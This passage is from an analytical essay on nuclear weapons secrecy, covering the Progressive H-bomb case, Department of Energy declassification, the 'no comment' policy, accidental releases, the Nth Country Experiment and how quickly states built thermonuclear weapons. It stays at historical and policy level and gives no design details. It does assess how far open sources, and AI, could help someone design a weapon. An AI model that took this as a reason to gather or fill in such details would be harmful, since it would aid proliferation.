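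The magazine appealed the injunction but proposed a slow timetable for written arguments, and did not properly ask for a faster one until 15 June. On 2 July the U.S. Supreme Court (1979) refused to order the appeal court to hurry, ruling that the defendants had given up any right to a faster hearing by waiting so long. A dissenting opinion held that appeal courts should review any ban on publication without unnecessary delay. The hearing remained scheduled for 10 September, more than five months after the injunction.

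By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had written an 18-page letter about the weapon. The *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in the magazine's home city, printed it on 16 September. The next day the government dropped its effort to stop Morland's article, as Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. Wellerstein attributes the letter's publication to a college newspaper, possibly because the government had obtained an order barring Berkeley's student paper, *The Daily Californian*, from printing it.

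The official reason for withdrawing was that the new publication had made the case moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have practical effect. Wellerstein thinks the government also feared it would lose. Knoll had said in June that Justice Department lawyers were telling reporters they wanted to be rid of the case, but that Energy Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on continuing. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's published decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), consists of the case details, the date 1 October and the word "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

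To prove that the article was dangerous, government scientists had meanwhile explained why in secret filings that only the judge and cleared lawyers and experts could read. The government told the court in its motion to end the case that some of this material was more sensitive than Morland's article. According to Babcock and O'Toole, officials noticed similarities between the language of the filings and Hansen's letter, and suspected that scientists helping the defence had leaked the filings. Lawyers for the magazine denied breaking the court's protective order.

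### What the courts left open

The appeals court never ruled, so the main legal questions remained as unsettled as they had been in February 1979. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private citizen's work as Restricted Data, whether a compilation of public facts can be Restricted Data when none of its parts is, or whether a judge may block publication of such a compilation in advance. Congress held hearings on the born secret doctrine but did not change the Act.

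Warren's opinions continue to provide precedent for judges in later classification cases, according to Parker (2009) in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Their authority is limited, though, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one was a preliminary order, based on written statements, that no appeal court reviewed.

The criminal inquiry was also inconclusive. The Department of Energy wanted to find the suspected leakers, and the Justice Department opened a preliminary inquiry. An espionage specialist there told Babcock and O'Toole that the government had used the Act in only one criminal prosecution, a classic spy case. Some of his colleagues thought any new prosecution would be flawed because the government had admitted to accidentally declassifying many of the same secrets. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would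 not prosecute.

### A bored audience and unhappy allies

When Morland explained the secret at a press conference, journalists responded with what he later called "polite uninterest". Wellerstein compares the secret to a magician's trick, which loses its appeal once the audience knows how it works. The journalists' boredom shows that much of the public's fascination had come from the secrecy itself. It is little evidence of the article's value to a weapon programme, since reporters were not the readers the government had feared.

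Many of Morland's allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought publishing the article was rash and did not help their cause. A former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later argued that it had failed to achieve its aims, because it increased neither public scrutiny of nuclear weapons nor pressure for arms control within the government. Morland believed the article contributed to the wave of anti-nuclear activism that followed. Neither claim is easy to test, because that activism had many other causes, including the arms race.

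The lawsuit brought the subject more attention than the magazine could have. Knoll thanked the government for making hundreds of thousands of people think about secrecy, and predicted that the article would come as "a great anti-climax". In Bostrom's terms, the attempt to suppress an information hazard had created an attention hazard, because anyone interested could learn from it that a determined amateur could find the answer.

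### How much came from open sources

Morland's success is the best-known evidence that an outsider can reconstruct a nuclear secret from public information, but he relied on interviews as well as public documents. In its appeal brief, the government alleged that he could write accurately only because he had "significant guidance" from someone with access to secrets. Morland and Knoll denied it, and no court tested the allegation. Even if nobody told him anything secret, the interviews could have helped him discard wrong answers, because an expert may hesitate, change the subject or laugh at a bad idea. The government's witnesses said that choosing among possible answers was the hard part. The case is therefore good evidence of what a persistent reporter can do with documents and interviews together, but weaker evidence of what a person or an AI model could do with the documents alone.

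Manning's work seems to fill this gap, because his editor said Manning had talked to nobody with a clearance. Government sources told Babcock and O'Toole that his articles repeated some of Morland's mistakes, which made them suspect a common informant. The editor replied that the two men could have made the same mistakes by using the same public materials. If he was right, the episode supports the defence's claim about libraries, but it also shows that public materials could lead two readers to the same errors. Manning did have an advantage over Morland, because he began after a widely reported lawsuit had revealed that an amateur had found something the government wanted to suppress. Warren also judged Manning's articles much vaguer than Morland's.

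None of these writers could check their own work. Morland changed parts of his account during the case, and Hansen's account was quite different from Morland's. But the government's reaction gave clues about whether they were right. In April 1979 physicists at Argonne complained to Senator John Glenn that officials had revealed information in public affidavits about the article's accuracy that no one could have deduced from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy responded by classifying their letter.

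## What is public today, and what is still secret?

The US government has released the general principle of the thermonuclear weapon in two sentences. In 1972 it declassified the fact that a fission primary triggers fusion reactions in a secondary. In 1979 it added that radiation from the fission explosion can transfer energy to the physically separate secondary to compress and ignite its fuel. Both sentences appear in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001), with a note under the second: "Any elaboration of this statement will be classified." The entries are dated only by year, so they do not show whether officials released the second sentence before or after they dropped the case against *The Progressive*.

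The department has released little since then. Wellerstein (2015), in *H-bomb headaches*, lists three short statements, including these two, that make up most of what the department lets its people say about thermonuclear weapons. The only picture it has approved since the 1990s shows two circles in a box. Wellerstein (2024) notes in *Did Sandia use a thermonuclear secondary in a product logo?* that the picture gives no sense of size or materials. Even so, the congressional committee investigating Chinese spying sensationalized it in 1999, although it was unclassified and Los Alamos had been handing it to visitors in a booklet. When Wellerstein requested the guide that sets these limits, the department sent him a copy with every image removed, apparently including the examples of what people may publish.

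### The lists of decisions

Each entry in the department's list records a decision about a piece of information rather than a document. Once the department declassifies a fact, reviewers no longer have to delete it from the documents they release. They may then be able to release thousands more pages, or none if the same pages contain other secrets.

Staff compiled the first edition, published in June 1994, by searching the files of three successive agencies for minutes, memoranda, press releases and old guides. Most of those documents were still secret. The seventh edition, dated January 2001, covers decisions going back to 1946, but the department warned that its files might hold others that nobody had found.

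The list also shows that a fact can be declassified without becoming known. The department admitted that it usually told only the classification officers who needed the news for their work. Scientists published papers on a subject when they heard it had been declassified, but the government rarely told the public. Someone who finds an unfamiliar fact about nuclear weapons therefore can't infer that it is secret.

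The government has sometimes declassified a whole field within a few years, as it did with fusion power, but it has done nothing comparable with thermonuclear weapons. In 1955 the only declassified facts about the fusion power programme were that the government was interested and where the work was going on. In 1959 the government released all information about the programme.

The eighth and last edition of the Department of Energy's list of declassified information is dated January 2002. It was marked "Official Use Only" and not published. The department released it after a freedom-of-information request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*.

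### The openness drive

The releases were concentrated in the 1990s. On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Energy Secretary, announced what she called the largest declassification in the department's history. O'Leary (1993) revealed in *Openness* that the government had kept 204 nuclear tests secret, about a fifth of the total, to stop the Soviet Union from monitoring them. She also disclosed how much plutonium the weapons plants had made and how much mercury one plant in Tennessee had used, figures that mattered to people living near the plants. The Department of Energy's *DOE Openness Initiative* lists further releases in June 1994, February 1996, and January and December 1997.

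In 1995 O'Leary's department also asked a group under Albert Narath to review all of its secrecy policy, which filled more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. The group invited comments from historians, environmentalists, journalists and private citizens. These commenters wanted to know about pollution, the size of the stockpile and experiments in which doctors had exposed people to radiation. But the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) records general agreement that critical design information must stay protected. A popular suggestion was to build "high fences" around the truly sensitive subjects and release most of the rest.

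The department published that report without its appendices on weapon design and weapon science. The openness drive was very large, but its main releases concerned the history, size and side effects of the weapons programme. The volume of declassified documents is therefore not evidence that bomb design is public.

Opinions differ on how much the drive changed. A review by the Federation of American Scientists calls it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report, though the reviewer had a minor role in the initiative and may be biased in its favour. He accepts Wellerstein's judgement that its lasting effect was limited. O'Leary's successors could not undo her disclosures, but they behaved more like her predecessors. In 1999, after contested allegations of Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered changes to security policy, including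 the declassification of documents, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. By January 2001 the Department of Energy was making far fewer declassification decisions and expected that to continue.

### Laser fusion

One of O'Leary's releases did come close to weapon physics. It covered inertial confinement fusion, in which researchers use powerful lasers to compress and heat a tiny amount of fusion fuel. They hope to produce energy this way, but some of the physics is also relevant to weapons, so for years American scientists could describe their progress only in general terms. Edward Teller, who supported the weapons programme, wrote to O'Leary's department four times asking it to open the field.

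O'Leary said that the department was releasing 80 per cent of the information and withholding the other 20 per cent because it might help someone build weapons. Nobody outside the department could check these figures, and it is not obvious how to measure a body of knowledge in percentages. It was fairly clear, though, that the department would release as much as the scientists could use without raising concerns about proliferation.

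By then secrecy was protecting less than it seemed to. *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994) reports that scientists in Japan, Germany and elsewhere were at last seeing detailed results from Livermore's laser. But the official announcement noted that researchers abroad were already publishing their own work, much of which duplicated American results that had stayed secret. The scientists of 1945 had predicted that facts of nature would be rediscovered in this way. Rediscovering these results, however, took trained physicists in foreign laboratories, and the experiments were peaceful ones that they could carry out themselves.

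### Releases since 2011

The later declassification decisions are mostly small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapon Declassification Decisions, 2011-2015* lists twenty that the department made between April 2011 and March 2015. One, in December 2011, released the size of the government's plutonium inventory, which allowed the department to publish a full history of its plutonium six months later.

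The Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* lists the titles of these decisions and of others up to August 2020. Six decisions between 2013 and 2018 made public the size of the American stockpile at the time. In others, the department acknowledged that the United States had once kept nuclear weapons in Okinawa, or disclosed how many had been at sea during part of the Cold War. A few concerned narrow technical facts about components. In April 2018, almost 25 years after O'Leary's speech, the department released the output of a computer program for laser fusion. On the same day it declassified something else, but censors deleted the name, so the public does not know what it was.

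The federation calls this a selection, so the department may have released information that is missing from it. Still, the titles show no general release of thermonuclear design information. Officials have mostly disclosed how many weapons there are, where they used to be and how much material the government holds.

### What the government still withholds

Besides detailed designs, the Department of Energy presumes that several other kinds of information are secret, under the July 2026 text of its regulation:

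- the behaviour of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where the data are useful mainly for weapon design
- the weaknesses of American weapons, including how someone might sabotage them or use them without authority
- where particular weapons are and how they perform
- the critical steps in producing nuclear material
- the special features of military reactors, especially those in ships

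The public may know when and where the United States tested a weapon and roughly how powerful the explosion was, but most of the measurements that designers took remain secret, as do the weapon design programs.

The 1997 review group offered a theory of which secrets can last. A rival cannot work out a shipping date or a war plan and has to steal it. The group agreed with the wartime scientists that skilled investigators can rediscover facts of nature, but it made an exception for scientific information that comes from nuclear explosions. Anyone could discover that information in theory, but in practice it may stay secret for a very long time, because an investigator would need some equally unusual way to get the same data. The group found it harder to predict how long methods and devices would stay secret. There may be several ways to do the same job, so a rival might search for years for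 the American one, or quickly invent another.

If the group was right, the test data and the programs that depend on them should stay secret longer than the general principle. The record since 1979 fits this, but it is weak evidence for the group's theory because the officials who believed the theory also decided what to release.

The 1951 report by Teller and Ulam, which contained the first workable proposal, shows how the department treats the details. A copy is online, but only a few paragraphs of its 20 pages are readable, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *The Infamous Teller-Ulam Report (1951)*, and several pages are entirely blank. The physicist Kenneth Ford, who worked on the first hydrogen bomb, describes the report as "mostly white space" in a collection of documents from the National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington. More than sixty years after Teller and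 Ulam signed the report, the government had not released the full text.

Ford's collection also includes the 146-page final report of the Princeton project he worked on, which is again mostly blank. The lengths of the deleted parts still show how much attention each subject received, which let him point out how Princeton and Los Alamos had divided the work. This may help a historian understand how the work was organised, but it would not help anyone design a weapon.

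In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero Based Regulating*, a rule under which its secrecy regulation would lapse after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless it drew significant objections. A lapse would not release any secrets, because the Atomic Energy Act establishes the category of Restricted Data, and only Congress can change the Act.

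### Why outsiders cannot check what they read

Much writing about thermonuclear weapons goes beyond the two official sentences. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it is right, because officials neither confirm nor deny it.

Wellerstein traces the "no comment" policy to the first years of the Atomic Energy Commission, when officials realised that telling a writer he had hit on a secret would reveal it. They sometimes quietly appealed to an editor's patriotism, but they generally let outsiders speculate. The policy sometimes failed because officials declined to comment on one paragraph of an article but commented at length on the next, which could suggest that the first contained a secret.

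The modern instructions, in the Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), define a comment as anything that helps an uncleared person find secret information or confirm that it is secret or accurate. Employees may read a magazine article that contains secrets, but they may not mark the revealing passage. They may collect articles about nuclear weapons if they don't limit the collection to those containing secrets, which would help others identify what is true. The department also warns employees against saying "no comment" selectively and suggests that they decline to discuss the whole type of information instead.

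The reasoning behind this can be put as a piece of probability. A reader who sees officials keep silent about a claim should revise the odds that it is true as follows:

odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the claim is true ÷ chance of silence if it is false)

If officials are equally silent about true and false claims, the fraction is 1 and the reader learns nothing from their silence. Suppose instead that they never comment on true claims but deny half of the false ones. The fraction becomes 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, and when officials stay silent, a reader who had thought a claim as likely true as false should now think it twice as likely true as false. So the policy requires officials to leave false claims uncorrected. Wellerstein thinks they would also rather say nothing than plant false information, because even a lie can narrow the range of possible truths.

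An account repeated in twenty books may be no better supported than one that appears in a single book, because the authors may have copied each other and officials will not correct their mistakes. An expert can reject a claim that contradicts known physics, but several incompatible designs might pass that test, and outsiders cannot build and explode them to find out which would work. Likewise, an AI model's fluent explanation of thermonuclear weapons may match the published accounts perfectly and still be wrong.

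### Kenneth Ford's memoir

The policy is hardest to apply when the writer is a former insider. Ford joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1950 and later wrote a memoir of it, *Building the H Bomb*. Because he had held a security clearance, he had agreed to let the government review what he wrote. The reviewers wanted him to remove about 10 per cent of the book. He declined, and the book came out in March 2015.

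Ford said he had taken the technical information from public sources and that nothing in the book could harm the United States or help another country build a hydrogen bomb. He added that much of this public material came from people who had held clearances. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford find sources and so was not a neutral judge, saw nothing in the text that seemed still secret to him.

The reviewers had to compare the manuscript with official guides, which allow very little. Whether Ford's information was already in print or would help a weapon programme was largely irrelevant to that comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) explains that Ford's scientific judgement deserved great weight, but that Congress gave the department the legal power to decide what is Restricted Data.

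There was also a reason to treat Ford more strictly than a journalist. An insider who repeats a public claim comes close to officially confirming it, even if he adds no new fact. Wellerstein compares Ford with Hans Bethe, whose article the Atomic Energy Commission censored in 1950. A month earlier, the same magazine had printed some of the same basic information in an article by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to the weapons work, and the Commission had not censored it. Ridenour was making an educated guess, but the same information from Bethe could have revealed to the Soviet Union that the scientists at Los Alamos had found no easy shortcut.

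That argument is stronger for 1950 than for 2015. In 1950 nobody had a workable design, and news about which approaches looked promising could have steered a rival's research. Ford was writing about the origins of a weapon that several countries had possessed for half a century. Confirming a historical detail might still have helped a newcomer somewhat, but the reviewers did not have to show how much.

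The department did not try to block publication or compel him to make the cuts. Wellerstein thought the department could probably have prosecuted but would not, because a trial would have been embarrassing and might have released more information. After the *New York Times* reported the dispute, the memoir reached first place in several of Amazon's physics and military categories.

### Files opened by mistake

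Officials sometimes release secrets themselves, as they did at Los Alamos in the 1970s. A 1995 executive order led agencies to open many old records, some of which contained nuclear information that the order did not cover. Congress demanded an account of what they had released.

By August 1999, auditors had examined about 948,000 pages and found Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data on some 14,890 (about 1.6 per cent) that agencies had wrongly released, according to the Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999). The department was reporting known incidents, not a random sample, so this is not a general error rate. Some of the documents had the wrong secrecy markings, while reviewers released others despite correct markings. The audits also caught about 22,500 more pages before release.

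The department took the releases seriously even though many of the weapons were old. It argued that older designs are often simpler and that a newcomer might find them easier to copy than modern ones. It also thought an official record was more valuable than the same claim in a magazine, because a designer who cannot test a weapon would gain confidence from knowing that a detail is genuine.

Evidence of harm was slight. The department found only one case with convincing evidence that a researcher had obtained and used the information, which concerned the deployment of weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s, not weapon design. But a foreign government that copied a file would have had no reason to disclose it, so the lack of further evidence is less reassuring than it sounds.

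Agencies then began re-examining opened files. The Department of Energy's current regulation still requires them to review historically valuable records under the plan that Congress set in motion in 1998. The 1997 review group had argued that even compromised information may be worth protecting, because fewer potential adversaries will have it than if the government stopped protecting it. This is a reasonable defence of the practice when a few people have seen the files in an archive, but it is much weaker once copies are on the internet.

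### A drawing on a slide

In 2024 Wellerstein came across a drawing that looked to him like the inside of a thermonuclear warhead. It was advertising engineering software from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. He found it in at least half a dozen public presentations, including one that Sandia staff gave in Luxembourg. Most of the presentations dated from about 2007 to 2011.

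Wellerstein thought an accidental leak extremely unlikely. Reviewers make mistakes, but many of them would have had to miss the same conspicuous picture for years. He concluded that the department must have regarded the drawing as unclassified and harmless. But he found no fully satisfying explanation for why an agency that normally avoids even the appearance of revealing a design would approve it.

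The episode is a warning that a picture in an official publication may not represent a real weapon, even though someone approved the publication for release on a government website. The people who know whether it does cannot say, because the policy is not to comment.

### The inventory

The table lists what is available about thermonuclear weapons and the fission weapons they depend on, drawing mainly on the American record. Tacit knowledge is hard to place in the table because much of it was never written down, so the government can't declassify it or lock it away as it would a document. It is unavailable to outsiders mainly because the people who have it work inside weapon programmes.

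| Kind of knowledge | Declassified | Published but unconfirmed | Leaked or released by mistake | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | The two official sentences of 1972 and 1979 | Longer accounts by journalists, historians and other outsiders | Secret reports on the open shelves at Los Alamos | Official elaboration of the two sentences |
| Detailed specifications | Isolated facts, many of them about old weapons | Outsiders' drawings and estimates | Designs that spies obtained; some design information in wrongly opened files | Detailed designs, for retired weapons as well as current ones |
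| Computer programs and test data | Dates, places and approximate power of tests; some laser fusion results | Outsiders' own calculations and models | Some test results in wrongly opened files | Weapon design programs and most measurements from tests |
| Tacit knowledge | General descriptions in official histories | Memoirs and interviews | Whatever skill spies or former staff could pass on in person | Most working skill, which few people have written down |

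## What have outsiders and states achieved with open or stolen information?

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two young physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, is the closest thing to a controlled test of how much someone can achieve with open information. The other evidence is less systematic and includes a student's paper, a spy's reports and the histories of seven national programmes. Much of it concerns fission bombs rather than thermonuclear ones.

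### Three physicists at Livermore

The name came from a worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth country to test one in 1960, analysts began to write of an "Nth country" because they could not tell how many more would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) traces the experiment to Pentagon officials who shared this worry. But the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents, thinks historians still need to find out why Livermore sponsored it.

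David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce with access only to unclassified technology. Under the rules, the weapon had to produce a "militarily significant" explosion, meaning that even a few such weapons would affect a small nation's foreign relations.

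The physicists received security clearances at the start because any weapon design they produced would be secret from the moment they created it. They could read anything in the open literature, use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid secret information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would reveal whether they were on the right track. Morland faced no such restriction when he interviewed weapon scientists a decade later, so the Livermore result is better evidence of what people can do with documents alone.

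The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year. The team had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the design went through what is described in the documents as a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of a television news programme. They did not learn how the experts had judged the design until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the report, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

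That was an expert's opinion of a design on paper. The plans apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but no shop tried to build the device. The team never had to produce fissile material, a major expense in the report's cost estimate, or deal with the problems of building such a device for the first time. Outsiders can't check the expert's opinion, because censors have withheld the report's conclusions and its list of sources. The team's isolation may also have been imperfect, since the physicists reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in print. Censors have withheld the details of those possible leaks too.

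When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not. The laboratory had selected these three strictly, and he placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But they made the job harder by passing over an approach that they admitted would have been much quicker, partly because the alternative was a more appealing problem. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results.

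The experiment provides an early baseline for what people can do without AI. It suggests that by 1967 a very able team could produce a plausible fission design from open sources. AI could therefore do little to raise such a team's chance of success on that task, though it might shorten the three person-years of work or let less able people do it. One team's success also doesn't show how often equally able teams would fail.

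The physicists did not think their result extended to the hydrogen bomb. They considered their fission design credible without a test, but added that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". They wrote this twelve years before Morland's article, so they had less to read than a later team would, but more reading would not have removed their objection about testing.

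### The Princeton student

Ted Taylor, a former weapon designer, argued in the early 1970s that fissile material was the only thing a terrorist group lacked to make a crude atomic bomb. John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, read about Taylor's argument in a seminar on arms control and decided to prove it. He described himself as a below-average physics student and reasoned that if he could design a workable bomb on paper, almost any intelligent person could.

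The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise Phillips on the condition that Dyson would give him no secret information. Phillips worked from declassified reports and his own calculations, and telephoned companies under false pretences. He handed in the paper in May 1976. Dyson gave it an A and removed it from circulation. The FBI never seized it, although IFLScience's *The FBI Once Confiscated A Student's Paper For Designing A Nuclear Bomb* repeats the story that it did.

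People have disagreed ever since about what Phillips proved. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, an article for Princeton's alumni magazine, says the paper made the public realise there were no nuclear secrets left. He adds that Phillips filled one gap with a guess, and that students argued for months over whether the design would work. The physicist Frank Chilton thought well of it. Dyson later wrote that the sketch of the bomb was "far too sketchy" for anyone to ask meaningfully whether it would explode.

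The first part of the paper frightened Dyson because Phillips, a 20-year-old, described how he had found his information quickly and with little effort. On Dyson's reading, the paper is good evidence of how easily a person could gather scattered material in 1976, but almost no evidence about designing a bomb. Many newspapers missed this distinction. Some reported that Phillips had discovered secrets, when he had set out to show that there were none, and a few implied that he had built a weapon.

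In February 1977, when Pakistan was already working towards a bomb, someone from its embassy tried to buy the paper, and Phillips went to the FBI. The attempt shows that at least one official thought a student's paper worth having. That is some evidence that governments may have a use for such papers, though it does not show that this one would have helped.

### What Klaus Fuchs gave away

Phillips could not know whether his sources were right. A spy who copies secret documents seems to avoid that problem, because the documents come from the people who know most. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 until June 1946 as a member of the British team and passed what he learned to the Soviet Union.

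Fuchs's reports on fission bombs were accurate and valuable. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of an American one. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) gives the common estimate that he saved the Soviet programme one year, or perhaps two.

Fuchs also knew the state of American hydrogen bomb research. In April 1946 he attended a secret conference at Los Alamos, chaired by Edward Teller, that reviewed the design the Americans then favoured. In 1952 Hans Bethe wrote a secret history of the programme for senior officials, and Hirsch and Mathews later obtained a censored copy through a freedom-of-information request. Bethe wrote that calculations in 1950 had proved "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program" wrong. He reasoned that if Soviet scientists had relied on Fuchs, they must have failed in the same way, and that Americans could "only be happy" about the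 wasted effort.

The American government had meanwhile reacted with alarm, as if the information Fuchs had given away were valuable. He confessed in January 1950, and Hirsch and Mathews conclude that the news definitely influenced President Truman's decision that March to begin an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Months later, American scientists found that their own design would not work.

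Bethe wrote partly to defend Los Alamos against the charge that it had moved too slowly, which came out of a quarrel between Teller and the rest of the laboratory. He had not seen any Soviet files. Teller held that the successful design was only "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946". If Teller was right, Fuchs could have given the Soviet Union a head start.

Soviet documents that became available after 1989 give each man some support. The historian Gennady Gorelik describes them in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. In the spring of 1948 Fuchs handed over another report, which contained an early form of the idea that solved the American problem three years later. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls that Vladimir Barkovsky, the intelligence officer who collected the papers in London, confirmed this at a conference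 in 1996. But Yakov Zeldovich, the theorist who studied the report, apparently failed to appreciate the idea. His group spent years on a Soviet version of the mistaken American design and had reached a dead end by January 1954. Much of the waste that Bethe hoped for did happen, even though the Soviet files already contained a better idea.

Andrei Sakharov's group, working separately, had tested a design of its own in August 1953, but could not improve it much further. Then, within a few months in 1954, the two groups arrived at a workable idea for a full hydrogen bomb. No known documents cover those months, and people who have studied the episode explain it in different ways:

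- German Goncharov, who worked in Sakharov's group, thought that the Soviet physicists went back to Fuchs's old report after a very large American test in March 1954.
- Thomas Reed, an American weapon designer, argues that a second spy supplied the idea.
- Gorelik thinks that Sakharov worked it out himself. Zeldovich then recognised it from Fuchs's report and added details, without telling Sakharov, who had never had permission to read the report.

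Reed made his case in a book with Danny Stillman. Historians called it sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, also suspected several spies, but the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) notes that accounts of the American project document no major episode of spying. According to *Soviet scientists speak out*, the Soviet designers Yuli Khariton and Yuri Smirnov rejected the KGB's claim that espionage, not science, produced the Soviet bomb. Spies and scientists were competing for credit, which is a reason to be careful with the recollections of both.

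Hirsch and Mathews propose that the Soviet Union may have learned from test debris rather than from a spy. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters debris around the world, and Bethe told them that capable scientists could have learned the essential point from the debris of the first American test in 1952. He admitted that he could not prove the Soviet Union had done so. Carson Mark, who took over Bethe's post at Los Alamos, doubted it, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, and *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* reports that Sakharov denied it when asked. The evidence for Britain is better, though second-hand. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from Soviet debris supplied by the United States. Secrecy laws could not have kept information from escaping this way while the tests continued.

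Zeldovich was one of the best physicists in the Soviet Union and had authentic documents from inside the American programme, but in 1948 he still could not tell which of the ideas in them mattered. Someone reading an unconfirmed public account has the same problem and less reason to trust the source. Identifying the important ideas is easier for a reader who can calculate or test which ones work, or who already knows which one succeeded.

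### How long each country took

The time between a country's first fission explosion and its first full thermonuclear test gives a rough idea of how hard the second step was.

| Country | First fission test | First full thermonuclear test | Interval | Disputes over the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | None of importance |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | Some count the test of August 1953, which would make it 4 years |
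| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | Some count the test of May 1957, which would make it 4 years 7 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | None of importance |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | Some count the test of December 1966, which would make it 2 years 2 months |
| India | May 1974 | May 1998 (claimed) | 24 years | An Indian defence scientist later said that the device fell short |
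| North Korea | October 2006 | September 2017 (claimed) | 10 years 11 months | Outsiders cannot confirm what kind of weapon it was |

Several of the dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under Bethe examined debris from the 1953 Soviet test and decided that the device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb because fusion had supplied too little of its power. The Soviet side replied that a bomber could carry its weapon, but not the first American device. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that one of the hydrogen bombs Britain announced in 1957 was very probably a large fission bomb, and points out that the journalists who watched could not have told the difference.

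India and North Korea have more recently claimed thermonuclear tests, and both claims are hard to verify from abroad. India's government maintains that its 1998 test succeeded, but K. Santhanam, who helped run the tests, said in 2009 that the thermonuclear device had performed well below expectations. North Korea's 2017 explosion was far larger than its earlier ones. Instruments in other countries can measure the size of an underground explosion, but size alone does not prove what kind of device produced it.

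If information had been the main obstacle, each country should have developed thermonuclear weapons faster than the last, since each could learn from more predecessors. China fits that pattern, but France does not. Billaud, a physicist in the French programme, blames weak official support until 1966. French leaders became impatient when China overtook them. According to Wellerstein, President de Gaulle asked an official whether France would be the only one of the five nuclear powers that "hasn't made it to the thermonuclear level". The time France took therefore reflects political will at least as much as scientific difficulty.

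Billaud recounts that a tip from a foreign source hastened France's first thermonuclear test. France already had fission weapons, trained scientists and a government that wanted results, so the people who received the tip could use it at once.

China's speed is harder to explain. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) confirms that China was the fastest of the five, and in the late 1980s Bethe called its success "a puzzle to which I have no solution". According to the summary of Zhang's article, Chinese physicists searched foreign newspapers desperately for any details about the weapon. The search suggests they thought even scraps of public information would be useful, but it doesn't show that any of it helped. They set off a full-scale hydrogen bomb twelve years before the central idea appeared in an American magazine.

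### Did publication do any harm?

The five established thermonuclear powers all developed hydrogen bombs between 1952 and 1968, while the central idea was an official secret. No other country is known to have joined them in the eleven years before Morland's article appeared or the ten years after it, with the possible exception of Israel. Since then, only India and North Korea have claimed to have the weapon. These dates don't reliably show that publication had no effect, because taken at face value they would suggest that it slowed the spread of hydrogen bombs, which is implausible.

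One difficulty is that very few countries could have used the information. A fission bomb has to come first, so Morland's article was of practical use only to a government that had one or would soon have one. Apart from the five powers that already had hydrogen bombs, the countries in that position in the 1980s were India, Pakistan, South Africa and Israel.

Some arithmetic shows how little can follow from so few cases. Leave Israel aside, and suppose that without publication each of the other three had a 10 per cent chance of developing a hydrogen bomb in that decade. Suppose also that publication, if it did harm, doubled the chance to 20 per cent. The probability that none of the three would succeed is then:

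- if publication made no difference: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 per cent
- if publication doubled the risk: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

A decade with no new hydrogen bombs is likely whether or not publication made a difference, so someone who began with even odds should end up only about 59 per cent confident that it didn't. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the three countries as independent, but any plausible figures would lead to a similarly weak conclusion.

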